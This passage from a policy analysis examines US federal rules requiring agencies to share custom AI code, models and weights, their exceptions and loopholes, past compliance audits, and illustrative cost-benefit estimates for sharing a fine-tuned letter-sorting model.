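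Almost none of these measures can affect weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. The Chinese government could stop its own companies from releasing more models. The US government can't prevent that, but it could make American agencies less dependent on those companies by supporting domestic open-weight models.

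### A trend or a low point

The near-tie of early 2025 looks more like a low point in a cyclical gap than a step towards permanent parity. The gap had reached a similar low in the summer of 2024. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI had spent the previous year making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than much more capable, which gave Llama 3.1 405B time to catch up. After o1-preview reopened the gap, DeepSeek closed most of it because o1-preview's new method was fairly easy to reproduce. The closed laboratories then applied that method with far more computing power and trained agents for long tasks, and the gap grew again.

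The gap is still smaller than it was in 2023. Another near-tie is quite possible, especially if closed developers pause or hold back their best models for long. It would probably last only if the companies publishing weights had computing power comparable to that of closed developers, or if progress at the frontier slowed.

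## What US agencies must share, and what they have shared

The federal rule on sharing AI is in section 2(b) of M-25-21 and takes up about half a page of the 25-page memorandum. It applies however far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and it covers a small model that predicts when a pump will fail as well as a chatbot.

### The rule word by word

An agency must "proactively share" its custom-developed code, models and weights with the rest of the federal government if they belong to an AI application in active use. This means the benefits agency must make its letter sorter available without waiting for the pensions agency to ask.

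Code is "custom-developed" if federal employees wrote it as part of their jobs, a contractor first produced it under a federal contract, or the government fully funded it in some other way. M-25-21 takes this definition from the *Federal Source Code Policy* (2016), also issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Throwaway experiments don't count, and neither do products developed for sale, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The rule applies to procured code as well as code written in-house.

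The 2016 definition mentions only code, but M-25-21 explicitly includes models and weights. An agency therefore can't comply by sharing only the code and withholding the trained model.

"In active use" excludes abandoned prototypes and, presumably, retired models. The duty also starts only once a tool is in use, so under this rule two agencies could spend a year building the same letter sorter without having to tell each other.

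Agencies must also release and maintain AI code as open-source software in a public repository, but only "where practicable". M-25-21 doesn't define "practicable", so an agency with few programmers could argue that it can't maintain public code. The requirement to publish also mentions only "AI code". That might include weights, since the rule begins by treating them as a kind of code, but a later sentence lists "AI code, models, and data" as separate things. Agencies clearly have to share weights with each other, but it is much less clear that they have to publish them.

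M-25-21 requires each chief AI officer to ensure that the agency lists, shares and releases its AI code, but it sets no deadline for doing so. It ends with a table of required actions and their due dates, such as appointing a chief AI officer within 60 days and publishing a compliance plan within 180 days. Sharing code and models isn't in the table.

### The four exceptions

An agency may withhold code or a model in four situations, and the same four apply to sharing inside government and to publication.

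- **Law.** A law or regulation restricts sharing. The examples given are patents and other intellectual property, export controls and classified information.
- **Risk to the country or the public.** Sharing would create an "identifiable risk" to national security, confidential government information, privacy, or people's rights or safety.
- **Contract.** The agency has signed a contract that prevents it from sharing.
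- **Risk to the agency.** Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programmes or operations, or to its systems or staff.

A lawyer can settle whether the first and third exceptions apply by reading the relevant law or contract. The other two need judgement, and M-25-21 doesn't specify how large or likely an identifiable risk must be. Almost any software carries some identifiable risk, so a reluctant agency could apply these two exceptions very broadly.

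The risk also depends on who receives the model. Suppose an agency has a model that flags suspicious benefit claims. If it published the weights, a fraudster could run false claims through the model until one passed. Giving the model to another benefits office would carry little of that risk and might help catch more fraud. The agency should apply the exceptions separately to other agencies and to the public, because a good reason not to publish a model often doesn't justify withholding it from the rest of government.

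Agencies already disagree about which AI is "high-impact", another judgement that M-25-21 leaves to them. The label covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and agencies must take extra precautions with it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that most uses of AI in hiring don't qualify. Its chief information officer thought "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the label too widely, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was more worried about the many agencies that had concluded a tool wasn't high-impact because it didn't make the final decision itself, even if it strongly influenced the outcome. Agencies will probably interpret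 "identifiable risk" just as unevenly.

The hiring advice also shows that M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, sixteen months after OMB issued it.

### What the rule leaves out

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as one for intelligence, weapons or military command. The exclusion depends on the system, not the department that owns it, so an ordinary office tool at the Defense Department would normally be covered.

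The rule also excludes most research, but it covers research meant to develop a particular application for an agency. It doesn't cover government-owned laboratories run by contractors, which operate some of the government's most powerful supercomputers. If one of these laboratories trained a large model for science, section 2(b) would not require it to share the weights. However, M-25-21 does apply to AI no matter how simple the model is or how little data it was trained on.

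Two other provisions affect what an agency can sensibly share. One is a warning that models may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them. Agencies "should" assess this risk, which is weaker than "must". A footnote adds that the risk differs from model to model, and that agencies shouldn't assume a model is as sensitive as its training data. The benefits agency therefore has to examine the sorter itself before deciding whether to share it, because the sorter may reveal details of the letters even if they stay locked away, but isn't confidential just because they are.

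The other is a preference for American AI. M-25-21 makes it US policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. This gives an agency a reason to start from an American model, even though the best Chinese open-weight models are stronger. It isn't a ban, and M-25-21 has no specific provision on downloaded weights. The choice of model matters more once the agency shares its work, because every agency that adopts the sorter also adopts the model it runs on.

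### From a 2016 pilot to a law

The sharing rule predates the current interest in AI. In 2016, OMB was worried that the government was paying more than once for nearly the same software. Federal agencies were spending over $6 billion a year on software in more than 42,000 transactions, and some had trouble establishing that a contractor had written a program for them. The 2016 policy required agencies to obtain the right to reuse new custom code across the government, list that code in an inventory and make it available to other agencies. Before commissioning new software, an agency had to check whether existing federal software would do the job, and then whether a commercial product would.

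The policy also included a three-year pilot programme that required each agency to publish at least 20 percent of its new custom code as open source each year. OMB already had examples of government code being reused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built a website for reading regulations, and the federal agency that regulates firearms adopted an early version of it. Philadelphia and Boulder reused the code of a federal site that counts visits to government web pages. Sharing within the federal government would have been enough for the firearms agency, but the two cities could reuse the code only because it was public.

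In 2024 an OMB memorandum on AI, M-24-10, applied the idea to AI models and weights. M-25-21 replaced it about a year later but kept the duty to share. The exceptions in M-25-21 closely follow the 2016 text, and both documents mistakenly call the Export Administration Regulations the "Export Asset Regulations". M-25-21 also kept the changes M-24-10 had made to the 2016 list. M-24-10 had dropped an exception that let an agency's chief information officer withhold code in the "national interest", and had added the exceptions for contracts and for the public's rights and safety.

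Congress turned much of the 2016 policy into law in December 2024 with the *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), usually called the SHARE IT Act. By 21 July 2025, agencies had to store their custom code where any federal employee could access it. They also had to publish basic information about the code, including any contract number and a link to where it is stored. The Act lets agencies decide when to withhold the code itself from the public, as JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code* notes.

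The Act covers code that federal employees wrote or revised from 21 June 2025 onward, so an old program comes under it as soon as someone updates it. For contractors' code, coverage depends on when the agency invited bids.

| | 2016 policy | SHARE IT Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | New custom code | Custom source code and the materials needed to build and run it | Custom code, models and weights for AI in active use |
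| Sharing inside government | Required | Required | Required |
| Publication | 20 percent of new code, for three years | Optional, except for basic information about the code | Required for AI code where practicable |
| Separate exception for contracts | No | No | Yes |
| Exception for risk to the agency's mission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports on withheld code | OMB | OMB, which reports to Congress | No reporting rule of its own |

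The Act automatically exempts classified code, code for national security systems, code developed by intelligence agencies, and any source code that an agency could withhold from the public under the Freedom of Information Act. That last exemption is surprisingly broad for a law about sharing inside government, because it can let an agency withhold code from another agency on the ground that it could withhold the code from the public. An agency's chief information officer can also exempt code if another law forbids sharing it, or if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to someone's privacy.

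A memorandum can't override a statute, so an agency that withholds source code under an exception in M-25-21 also needs an exemption under the Act. The Act has no exemption for code just because sharing it would disrupt an agency's operations, so the benefits agency couldn't withhold the sorter's source code for that reason alone. The Act is also harder to change, because only Congress can repeal it, while OMB can replace M-25-21 as easily as it replaced M-24-10. The official compilation of the *SHARE IT Act* describes it as unamended.

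### Whether the SHARE IT Act covers weights

The Act defines source code as "computer commands written in a computer programming language". Weights don't fit that definition because nobody wrote them as commands. Going by that definition alone, the Act would require the benefits agency to share the program that feeds letters to the model, but not the model itself.

But agencies also have to share "other key technical components" of their code, including "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code". The letter sorter can't sort anything without its weights, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the weights are an artifact required to deploy it. (The Act's list also includes "data models", but in ordinary software that phrase means a description of how a database is organised.)

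The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, since another agency could do little with a sorter that had no weights. But Congress could have named weights and didn't. The uncertainty matters little for now, because M-25-21 explicitly covers weights. If a later administration withdrew the memorandum, the duty to share weights would depend on how agencies and courts interpreted "artifacts".

### How contracts can defeat the rule

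The contract exception in M-25-21 creates a loophole. An agency that pays a company to build a model can agree to let the company keep all the rights, and the agency then does not have to share the model.

A companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, partly addresses this. It requires AI contracts to state clearly what the government and the contractor each own. Agencies must also have procedures to avoid depending on a single supplier and to keep everything needed to run a system available for as long as they may need it. Contractors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial AI on its non-public data or on the results the system produces from that data. These rules apply to contracts put out to bid, and older contracts extended, on or after 30 September 2025.

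M-25-22 requires agencies to settle who owns what, but its contract terms don't guarantee that the government will get the right to share. The SHARE IT Act is stricter, because it requires an agency that pays for custom software to obtain enough rights for the whole government to access, use, share and modify the code. In new contracts, this largely ensures that the government can share source code, but it covers model weights only if they count as part of the code.

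The Act also gave the government until 23 December 2025 to make any necessary changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. That deadline fell during an overhaul of the entire regulation. In September 2025, the council in charge posted interim text for Part 27, which covers patents, data and copyrights, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). The law firm PilieroMazza notes that the new text keeps a standard clause for works made specially for the government but removes the instruction on when to use it. That probably leaves more to the judgement of the official drafting the contract.

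CGP's *Friday Flash 06/26/2026* (2026) reported that the overhaul's first formal proposals came out in June 2026, which was six months after the Act's deadline. One proposal absorbs seven unfinished rule changes on matters such as TikTok and foreign drones, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. None of the seven concerns the SHARE IT Act. Agencies must still obtain the rights the Act requires, because that duty applies to them directly, but contracting officers are more likely to remember to obtain those rights if a standard clause includes them.

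The General Services Administration has issued its own AI contract language through a "deviation", a departure from the standard regulation. The language took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

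### One letter sorter, built two ways

Suppose the benefits agency fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model on old letters, as before, and a veterans' agency builds the same kind of sorter with a rented closed model. The table applies M-25-21 to each part of both systems.

| Part of the system | Benefits agency, open-weight model | Veterans' agency, closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Code that scans letters and files the results | Must share; must publish where practicable | Must share; must publish where practicable |
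| Written instructions to the model | Should share | Should share |
| Original model | Other agencies can download it themselves | Other agencies need their own contract |
| Fine-tuned weights | Must share inside government unless an exception applies; should probably not publish | The developer normally keeps them |
| Old letters | Must protect | Must protect |
| Accuracy on test letters | Can share and publish | Can share and publish |

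The connecting code is the simplest part to share because both agencies paid for it and use it, and it contains no personal details. Neither agency has a good reason to withhold it unless it reveals a weakness in an agency's computer systems.

It is less clear whether the written instructions count as code. A page of plain English explaining how to recognise an appeal isn't code in the usual sense, but the sorter won't work properly without it. Sharing the page takes almost no effort, so neither agency gains much by arguing about the definition.

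The hardest decision is whether the benefits agency must share its fine-tuned weights. They are custom-developed and in active use, so the agency must share them unless an exception applies. The likely exception is privacy, because the agency trained the model on letters containing details of people's illnesses and bank accounts. M-25-21 calls for an assessment at this point, so the agency should test whether the model reveals any of those details. If it doesn't, the agency must give the weights to the pensions agency. If it does, the agency could remove the personal details from the letters, retrain the model and share that version. It must share the connecting code either way, because the privacy risk comes from the weights.

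Publication calls for more caution because the benefits agency can't recall weights it has published, and a test that finds no leak doesn't prove that nobody will ever find one. A small remaining risk might be acceptable when the recipient is one agency with its own privacy duties, but not when anyone can download the weights. The original model's licence also still applies after fine-tuning, including any ban on certain uses or requirement to use a particular name.

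The veterans' agency has no weights to share. But if it paid the developer to fine-tune the model, the adapted weights might count as custom-developed, because the developer first produced them under a federal contract and M-25-21 covers procured models. The adapted weights also contain nearly everything that makes the original model valuable, so the developer would almost certainly refuse to hand them over, and the contract would probably allow it to refuse.

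M-25-21 requires agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance as well as code and models. If the two agencies tested their sorters on similar letters, a third agency could use their results to see whether the closed model was accurate enough to justify paying for it.

An agency that uses a shared model is responsible for how it uses it. If the pensions agency used the sorter's output as a principal basis for refusing claims, the sorter would be high-impact AI there, even if the benefits agency used it only to direct letters to the right desk. The pensions agency would have to test the sorter before using it and assess its effects on the public. Since it would have the weights, it could examine the model directly. An agency without access to a model or its code has to test it from outside, by sending it queries or by giving the developer test data and receiving the results.

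### The Defense Department's missed target

The best-documented test of a federal sharing rule involved ordinary software. Congress required the Defense Department to take part in the 20 percent pilot. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Information Technology* (2019) that the department had released less than 10 percent of its custom code by July 2019, almost three years after the pilot began.

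The department's chief information officer sent instructions about the pilot to its branches in October 2018. Two months later, GAO interviewed 11 officials who managed software across the department, and seven didn't know that the law required the pilot.

The department also couldn't agree on how to measure 20 percent. Counting lines of code would undervalue a short program that took years of research. Counting hours would undervalue a good idea coded in an afternoon, and counting projects would ignore both size and effort. AI would raise the same difficulty. The letter sorter might consist of a few hundred lines of code and several billion weights, and an agency that shared only the code could count that as sharing one project or almost nothing.

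The department rejected GAO's recommendation that it meet the target. It argued that most of its custom software was for weapons and too sensitive to release, and that the department was too large to list all its software projects. GAO replied that the department could choose which code to publish and leave out anything sensitive. GAO had the better argument about weapons, because the 2016 policy didn't cover code for national security systems. The department's point about its size was more serious, because it couldn't tell whether it had released 20 percent of its custom code without knowing the total.

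Under its original terms, the pilot ended in August 2019, a month before GAO published its audit. GAO later closed its recommendation on the 20 percent target because the pilot had expired, not because the department had met the target. The department carried out the other three recommendations. It set milestones for securing rights to its code and for listing that code, created a group to promote open-source work, and in 2022 found a way to measure how many of its computer systems had released code.

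The audit shows that a written rule can go largely unnoticed by the people who have to carry it out, even when it sets a numerical target and has an act of Congress behind it. It doesn't show that sharing inside government fails, because the 20 percent target applied to publication. M-25-21 sets no numerical target or deadline, so an auditor would find it even harder to show that an agency had broken it.

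### What other agencies have done

The SHARE IT Act gave each agency until June 2025 to adopt a policy on sharing code. The Interior Department, which manages public land and natural resources, signed its policy on 2 February 2026, more than seven months late, although it already had an open-source policy from 2021.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *2025 Open-Source Software Policy* (2025) requires staff to keep all new custom code in approved repositories that every federal employee can search and read. Developers who want an exemption must apply to the chief information officer's office, which must justify each exemption in a yearly report. The policy recommends making code public but doesn't require it. Code that the department's employees wrote entirely themselves carries a notice that lets anyone use it, even commercially.

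This arrangement avoids one of the Defense Department's problems, because sharing is the default and withholding takes extra work. The policy is less helpful for AI because it never mentions model weights, although it counts AI agents that write code as developers. A team with a fine-tuned model would have to work out whether the weights were among the "artifacts" needed to run its code, or notice that M-25-21 covers them separately. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish AI code where practicable, while Interior only recommends publication.

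The digital service of the federal Medicare agency, DSACMS, hosts guidance on the 2016 policy that still describes the 20 percent pilot as a requirement. It may keep the page only as a record, but the page could easily mislead a programmer looking for the current rules. The Social Security Administration, which handles benefit letters, told its readers about the newer law in March 2025 in *The President Signs H.R. 9566*.

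The number of AI models that agencies have shared is harder to establish, because none of the three rules requires a count. M-25-21 requires most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An entry for a letter-sorting tool could describe a model that any agency can copy or a subscription service that can't be copied. M-25-21 doesn't itself require agencies to state whether the code or weights are available, though it leaves the details of the list to later instructions from OMB.

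The SHARE IT Act should eventually produce better evidence. OMB must set reporting standards that cover how often agencies reuse each other's code and whether anyone maintains it. It must also publish a yearly list of the exemptions that agencies' chief information officers have granted. GAO has until 23 December 2026 to report to Congress on how well the Act is working. However, if these reports count only source code, they could show a lot of code sharing but not whether agencies had shared any model weights. Congress provided no extra money, so agencies have to pay for the sharing and record-keeping from their existing budgets.

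### A public model in Switzerland

The Swiss consortium took a different approach by publicly releasing its national language model with the training data and code. US rules are weakest on public release. The Swiss model was also general-purpose, rather than a tool that an office had built for its own work.

The consortium trained its model on data it could publish, so the only training data the weights could reveal is already public. This avoided the benefits agency's hardest problem, which is that the letters that make its sorter useful are confidential. A Swiss office that fine-tuned the national model on similar letters would also have to decide whether to share the result.

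## The case for sharing and what it costs

A legal requirement to share doesn't make sharing worthwhile. The argument for sharing AI models depends on five claims, all of which must be true for sharing to save money: open-weight models are good enough for much government work, agencies can adapt them, an agency can pass on its adapted model, other agencies have the same need, and reusing the model costs less than building another.

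### Which steps depend on the gap

Open-weight models are good enough to sort letters, but for long or unusual work an office may still need a closed model, whose weights it can't share.

Adapting a model takes computers, staff who know how to train it, and labelled examples, and an agency needs all of these even if the gap between open and closed models narrows. Adaptation may be the weakest step in practice, because the savings that supporters of sharing cite come from websites, contracts and other ordinary software rather than fine-tuned models. Whether an agency can then share its adapted model depends on the licence, any contract and what the model reveals about its training data.

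Agencies' needs can differ. The pensions agency also receives appeals, but it may define them differently, and a veterans' agency may receive far more handwritten letters. Each difference requires more retraining and testing.

Shared services have had mixed results even in accounting, which ought to be an easy case because every agency does it. GAO's *Financial Management Shared Services* (2025) reports that earlier moves to shared services did not consistently save money or satisfy the agencies using them. Agencies and providers had trouble with changing requirements, unclear responsibilities and funding for projects lasting several years. The comparison with shared code isn't exact, because an agency can change code it has copied but has to ask the provider to change a shared service. Demand can also grow quickly. Agencies' purchases of services and products through the Treasury's financial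 marketplace rose from about $3 million in 2023 to more than $183 million in 2024.

Agencies also have to know what others have built. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) describes a GAO review of four agencies, none of which regularly collected and shared the lessons it had learned from buying AI. Agencies that don't share those lessons may also not tell others about the tools they build, such as a letter sorter.

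| Step | Effect of a wider performance gap |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models are good enough | The step fails, first for hard tasks |
| Agencies can adapt them | Little or none |
| An agency can pass its adapted model on | None |
| Other agencies have the same need | None |
| Reuse costs less than building again | Little, though rapid progress makes a shared model go out of date |

The case for sharing ordinary code doesn't depend on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If two agencies need the same program for scanning letters, the second can save money by copying the first agency's code.

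### What the 6, 9 and 12 billion dollars count

Supporters of sharing often begin with the government's total spending on software. The oldest of the three common figures, more than $9 billion a year in over 50,000 transactions, comes from *Building on Progress* (Scott and Rung, 2015). Scott and Rung, then the government's chief information officer and chief acquisition officer, were announcing a plan to manage software licences better. OMB repeated the figure in a March 2016 draft of the federal source code policy, but acknowledged that a large portion of government software was off-the-shelf and needed no custom code.

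*Category Management Policy 16-1* (Rung and Scott, 2016) gave a figure of $6 billion, in 42,000 transactions, by June 2016. The memorandum covers commercial licences and their maintenance, "not custom services or the development of new software". Rung and Scott did not explain the drop. It seems more likely that they changed what they counted than that spending fell by a third within six months.

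The $6 billion therefore probably includes little or no custom code, the only kind the sharing rules cover. But OMB used the figure two months later to introduce the final source code policy. The office of Rep. Nick Langworthy, who sponsored the SHARE IT Act in the House, then described it in *Langworthy, Cruz Legislation to End Wasteful Federal Spending on Redundant Software* as annual spending "on software development", part of which paid for custom code.

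The $12 billion figure comes from the Act's Senate sponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the bill, *Source Code Harmonization And Reuse in Information Technology (SHARE IT) Act*, shows that the figure covers both custom code and products such as Microsoft Word, but doesn't give the share of each.

None of the three figures measures what sharing would save. Estimating that also requires knowing how much of the spending is on custom code, how much of that code duplicates existing work, and how much an agency saves by reusing a program. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the $12 billion pays for custom code, a tenth of that code duplicates another agency's, and reuse saves half the cost. Sharing would then save $120 million a year, or 1 percent of the total. Doubling all three guesses would raise the saving to $960 million. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment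 in the Nature of a Substitute*, a draft of the SHARE IT Act, called for a GAO estimate of how often agencies buy duplicate software and what it costs them, which would replace some of these guesses.

### What reuse has saved so far

The best example is a template for federal websites, introduced in 2015. It had saved more than $18 million by the time of the Senate Commerce Committee's summary. Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law* reports that a General Services Administration team estimated in 2019 that the template saved $100,000 per project. The two figures would agree if about 180 projects had used it. That is a real saving, but fewer agencies need the same letter sorter than need nearly the same website.

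Other examples are weaker evidence for sharing code. The Senate Commerce Committee also cites a 5 percent saving on mapping software, but that came from a shared contract that cut paperwork. The sponsors' announcement, *Peters and Cruz Introduces Bipartisan Bill* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee), mentions $450 million saved under an earlier law. That law reduced duplicate software purchases, which doesn't require sharing code.

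For applications built on Salesforce, a commercial platform, Scott and Rung expected reuse to save 50 to 80 percent of development costs, or $250,000 to $400,000 on a $500,000 application. That range is probably too high for custom code in general, because moving a program between agencies that already use the same platform is much easier than fitting it into a different computer system.

Remy DeCausemaker, who leads open-source work at the federal Medicare agency, gave a larger estimate in GovCIO Media & Research's *Fed Efficiency Drive Includes Code-Sharing Law, Metahumans* (2025). Reusing 1 percent of the agency's code would save $5 million, and reusing half would save about $250 million. These hypothetical figures imply that the code cost about $500 million and that reuse saves its full cost, but an agency still has to adapt and test the code it reuses.

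The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, counted no savings. Its *S. 3594, Source code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024) estimated that the bill's policies and reports would cost $2 million through 2029. Twenty website projects at $100,000 each would cover that. But CBO left out the cost of most of the work of sharing because it considered that work already required by the 2016 policy. Thirteen agencies were still not sharing lists of their code when the Act passed, according to Federal News Network, so they had work to do that CBO's estimate didn't include.

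### What open-source software is worth

DeCausemaker also cited a much larger figure, $8.8 trillion, as the cost of rewriting the world's open-source software. That figure comes from a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains their method in *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software*.

Hoffmann and colleagues used records of the open-source packages that firms build into their products, together with scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, estimated how many hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied the hours by wages. They estimated that writing all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.2 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion. If every firm had to write its own copy of every package it used, the cost would be $8.8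 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The second number is about 2,100 times the first because the average package, weighted by its cost, has about 2,100 users. Nearly all the value therefore comes from the number of users, and the US government has far fewer potential users for any program. DeCausemaker counted 400 federal agencies, and perhaps five of them need a letter sorter. The research also covers software that anyone can download, so it supports public release more directly than sharing inside government.

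Whitacre (2024) points out in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* that firms wouldn't rewrite everything themselves. If free software disappeared, companies would start selling replacements, and most firms would buy them. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix, where one firm rebuilds each package and sells it to the rest, and get a value of only $177 million. That seems too low, because it is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the software once, but $8.8 trillion is too high an estimate of what firms would pay. Whitacre also points out that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the Hoffmann study.

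*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) lists maintenance and non-technical work among the things that counting lines of code misses. The method would miss nearly everything in a fine-tuned model, since most of the work is labelling examples and testing, and the weights aren't lines of code.

*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) sets out a method that partly answers Whitacre's objection. It values free software at the price a user avoids paying for an equivalent product, or at the cost of building a replacement if no equivalent is for sale. In its worked example, software becomes obsolete after five years. By this method, if the pensions agency could rent a good commercial letter sorter for $50,000 a year, a free copy of the benefits agency's sorter would save it at most $250,000 over five years, even if building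 one would cost $500,000.

### When sharing pays

These considerations lead to a simple rule. Sharing pays when

N × S > C + H

N is the number of agencies likely to reuse the work. S is the amount each of them saves, which is the cost of its cheapest alternative minus the cost of adapting the shared version. C is the cost of cleaning, documenting, reviewing and maintaining the work for others. H is the expected harm, or the chance of something going wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. The cost of building the original doesn't count, because the first agency has already spent that money.

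Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh give example cost ratios for ordinary software: reusing a component costs 20% as much as writing a new one, and making a component reusable costs 50% more than writing it for a single use. At these ratios, reusing the component once saves 80% of the cost of writing a new one, which more than covers the extra 50%. But the ratios are teaching examples, and they leave out later maintenance and any harm.

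This example applies the rule to the code that connects the benefits agency's model to its filing system. The figures are illustrative, though the first two are based on the lower end of Scott and Rung's range.

| Item | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Cost for another agency to build the same code | $500,000 |
| Saving for each agency that reuses it | $250,000 |
| Cleaning, documenting and reviewing | $150,000 |
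| Extra maintenance, $60,000 a year for five years | $300,000 |
| Expected harm, a 1 percent chance of $2 million in damage | $20,000 |
| Total cost of sharing | $470,000 |

If two other agencies reuse the work, their savings cover the cost of sharing it. If their systems were so different that each agency saved only $100,000, it would take five. Maintenance is the largest cost, and without it one agency would be enough.

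The fine-tuned model goes out of date sooner. Suppose another agency would spend $300,000 to make its own, and that such a model is useful for 18 months, after which the letters have changed or a newer open-weight model is worth switching to. Testing and adjusting a shared copy costs $60,000. Sharing costs the benefits agency $200,000: $100,000 for privacy tests and documentation, $50,000 for support, and $50,000 in expected harm from a 1 percent chance of a leak that does $5 million in damage. An agency that reuses the model saves money only for the months of useful life that remain when it starts using it.

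| Useful months left | Saving for each reuser | Reusers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $240,000 | 1 |
| 12 | $140,000 | 2 |
| 9 | $90,000 | 3 |
| 5 | $23,000 | 9 |
| 3 | A loss of $10,000 | Sharing never pays |

If a shared model stays useful for 18 months, a six-month privacy review followed by three months of testing at the pensions agency would leave nine useful months. Delay can therefore matter more than the size of the original saving. The 18-month figure is a guess. A model that only sorts letters might last much longer, since newer models don't make an old one less accurate. The useful life could be shorter for demanding work, since the lead among open-weight models passed from GLM-5.2 in June 2026 to Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

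The benefits agency can also share things that stay useful for longer than the weights, such as its training code, its instructions for labelling letters and its testing method. Another agency could use these to fine-tune whatever open-weight model is best at the time. That agency would have to label its own letters, so it would save less at first, but it wouldn't get an outdated model.

### Who pays for maintenance

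If three agencies reuse the connecting code, they save $750,000 and the government as a whole gains $280,000. But the benefits agency pays for the cleaning, reviewing and maintenance and gets none of the savings. A manager who cared only about the agency's own budget wouldn't share. This may be one reason so many agencies ignored the 2016 policy. Congress added no money when it made sharing a legal duty.

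Ordinary open-source software has a similar weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 3,000 programmers produced over 93 percent of its value, so many firms depend on the continued work of a few people. A government program might depend on one employee at the benefits agency, who could leave or be reassigned.

The problem is fairly easy to solve when the total saving is large enough. If each of the three reusers paid the benefits agency $160,000, the payments would cover the full $470,000, and each reuser would still be $90,000 better off. A central team could also take over maintenance. Without one of these arrangements, an agency that copies shared code should assume it will have to maintain the code itself and count that cost before deciding.

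### What contractors lose

Contractors write much of the government's custom code, and they may charge more or decline to bid if they can't keep exclusive rights to it. Suppose a company spends $500,000 on a program and hopes to sell it to three agencies for $200,000 each. If the first contract gives the whole government the right to copy the program, the company can make only one sale and would have to charge $600,000 to earn the same amount.

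If all three agencies need the program, the government pays the same total either way, though the first agency pays all of it. If only one agency needs it, the government pays $600,000 instead of $200,000. The objection is therefore strongest for programs that other agencies are unlikely to reuse. A blanket requirement to buy rights for the whole government, like the one in the SHARE IT Act, applies to those programs too.

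The government has long expected to pay something for these rights. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Federal Source Code Policy* (2016), a law firm's summary, notes that agencies in the pilot programme would have to negotiate rights that reflected the value of publishing the code. How much prices rise in practice is uncertain. Much custom code has no other buyer, so exclusive rights to it are worth little to the company that wrote it.

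Sharing code may also lower the price of later work. OMB argued in 2016 that when code is public, companies competing to maintain or improve it can study it before they bid. If only the original contractor has the code, it faces little competition for that work, and the agency could lose more through years of expensive maintenance than it saved on the original contract.

### Dependence on one supplier

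Closed AI models carry a risk that OMB calls "vendor lock-in", which means that a customer can't leave a supplier without substantial cost or inconvenience. An agency with an open-weight model can move it to a different cloud company or to its own computers, though the agency still relies on the original developer for a better version.

The market for closed models is concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The article's writer, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain if customers moved to them. The estimate covers only companies, so it doesn't show how much federal agencies depend on these providers.

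Kostanyan also argues that outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, while developers of closed models design their own safety tests and publish the results. This overstates the difference somewhat, because the British and American institutes have tested closed models too. But those institutes need the developer's cooperation for some tests, and an agency holding the weights doesn't. The benefits agency could run its sorter on a million made-up letters and examine the sorter's internal calculations without asking anyone. It would need staff who could interpret the results, and it still couldn't see the original training data.

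### The June order on Anthropic's models

The June 2026 interruption of access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is well documented, although the government kept the order behind it secret, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*.

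Both models went offline on 12 June. The government allowed some access to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, but Mythos 5 was available only to American organisations the government had approved, as Newsday (2026) reported. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions, according to Baran (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

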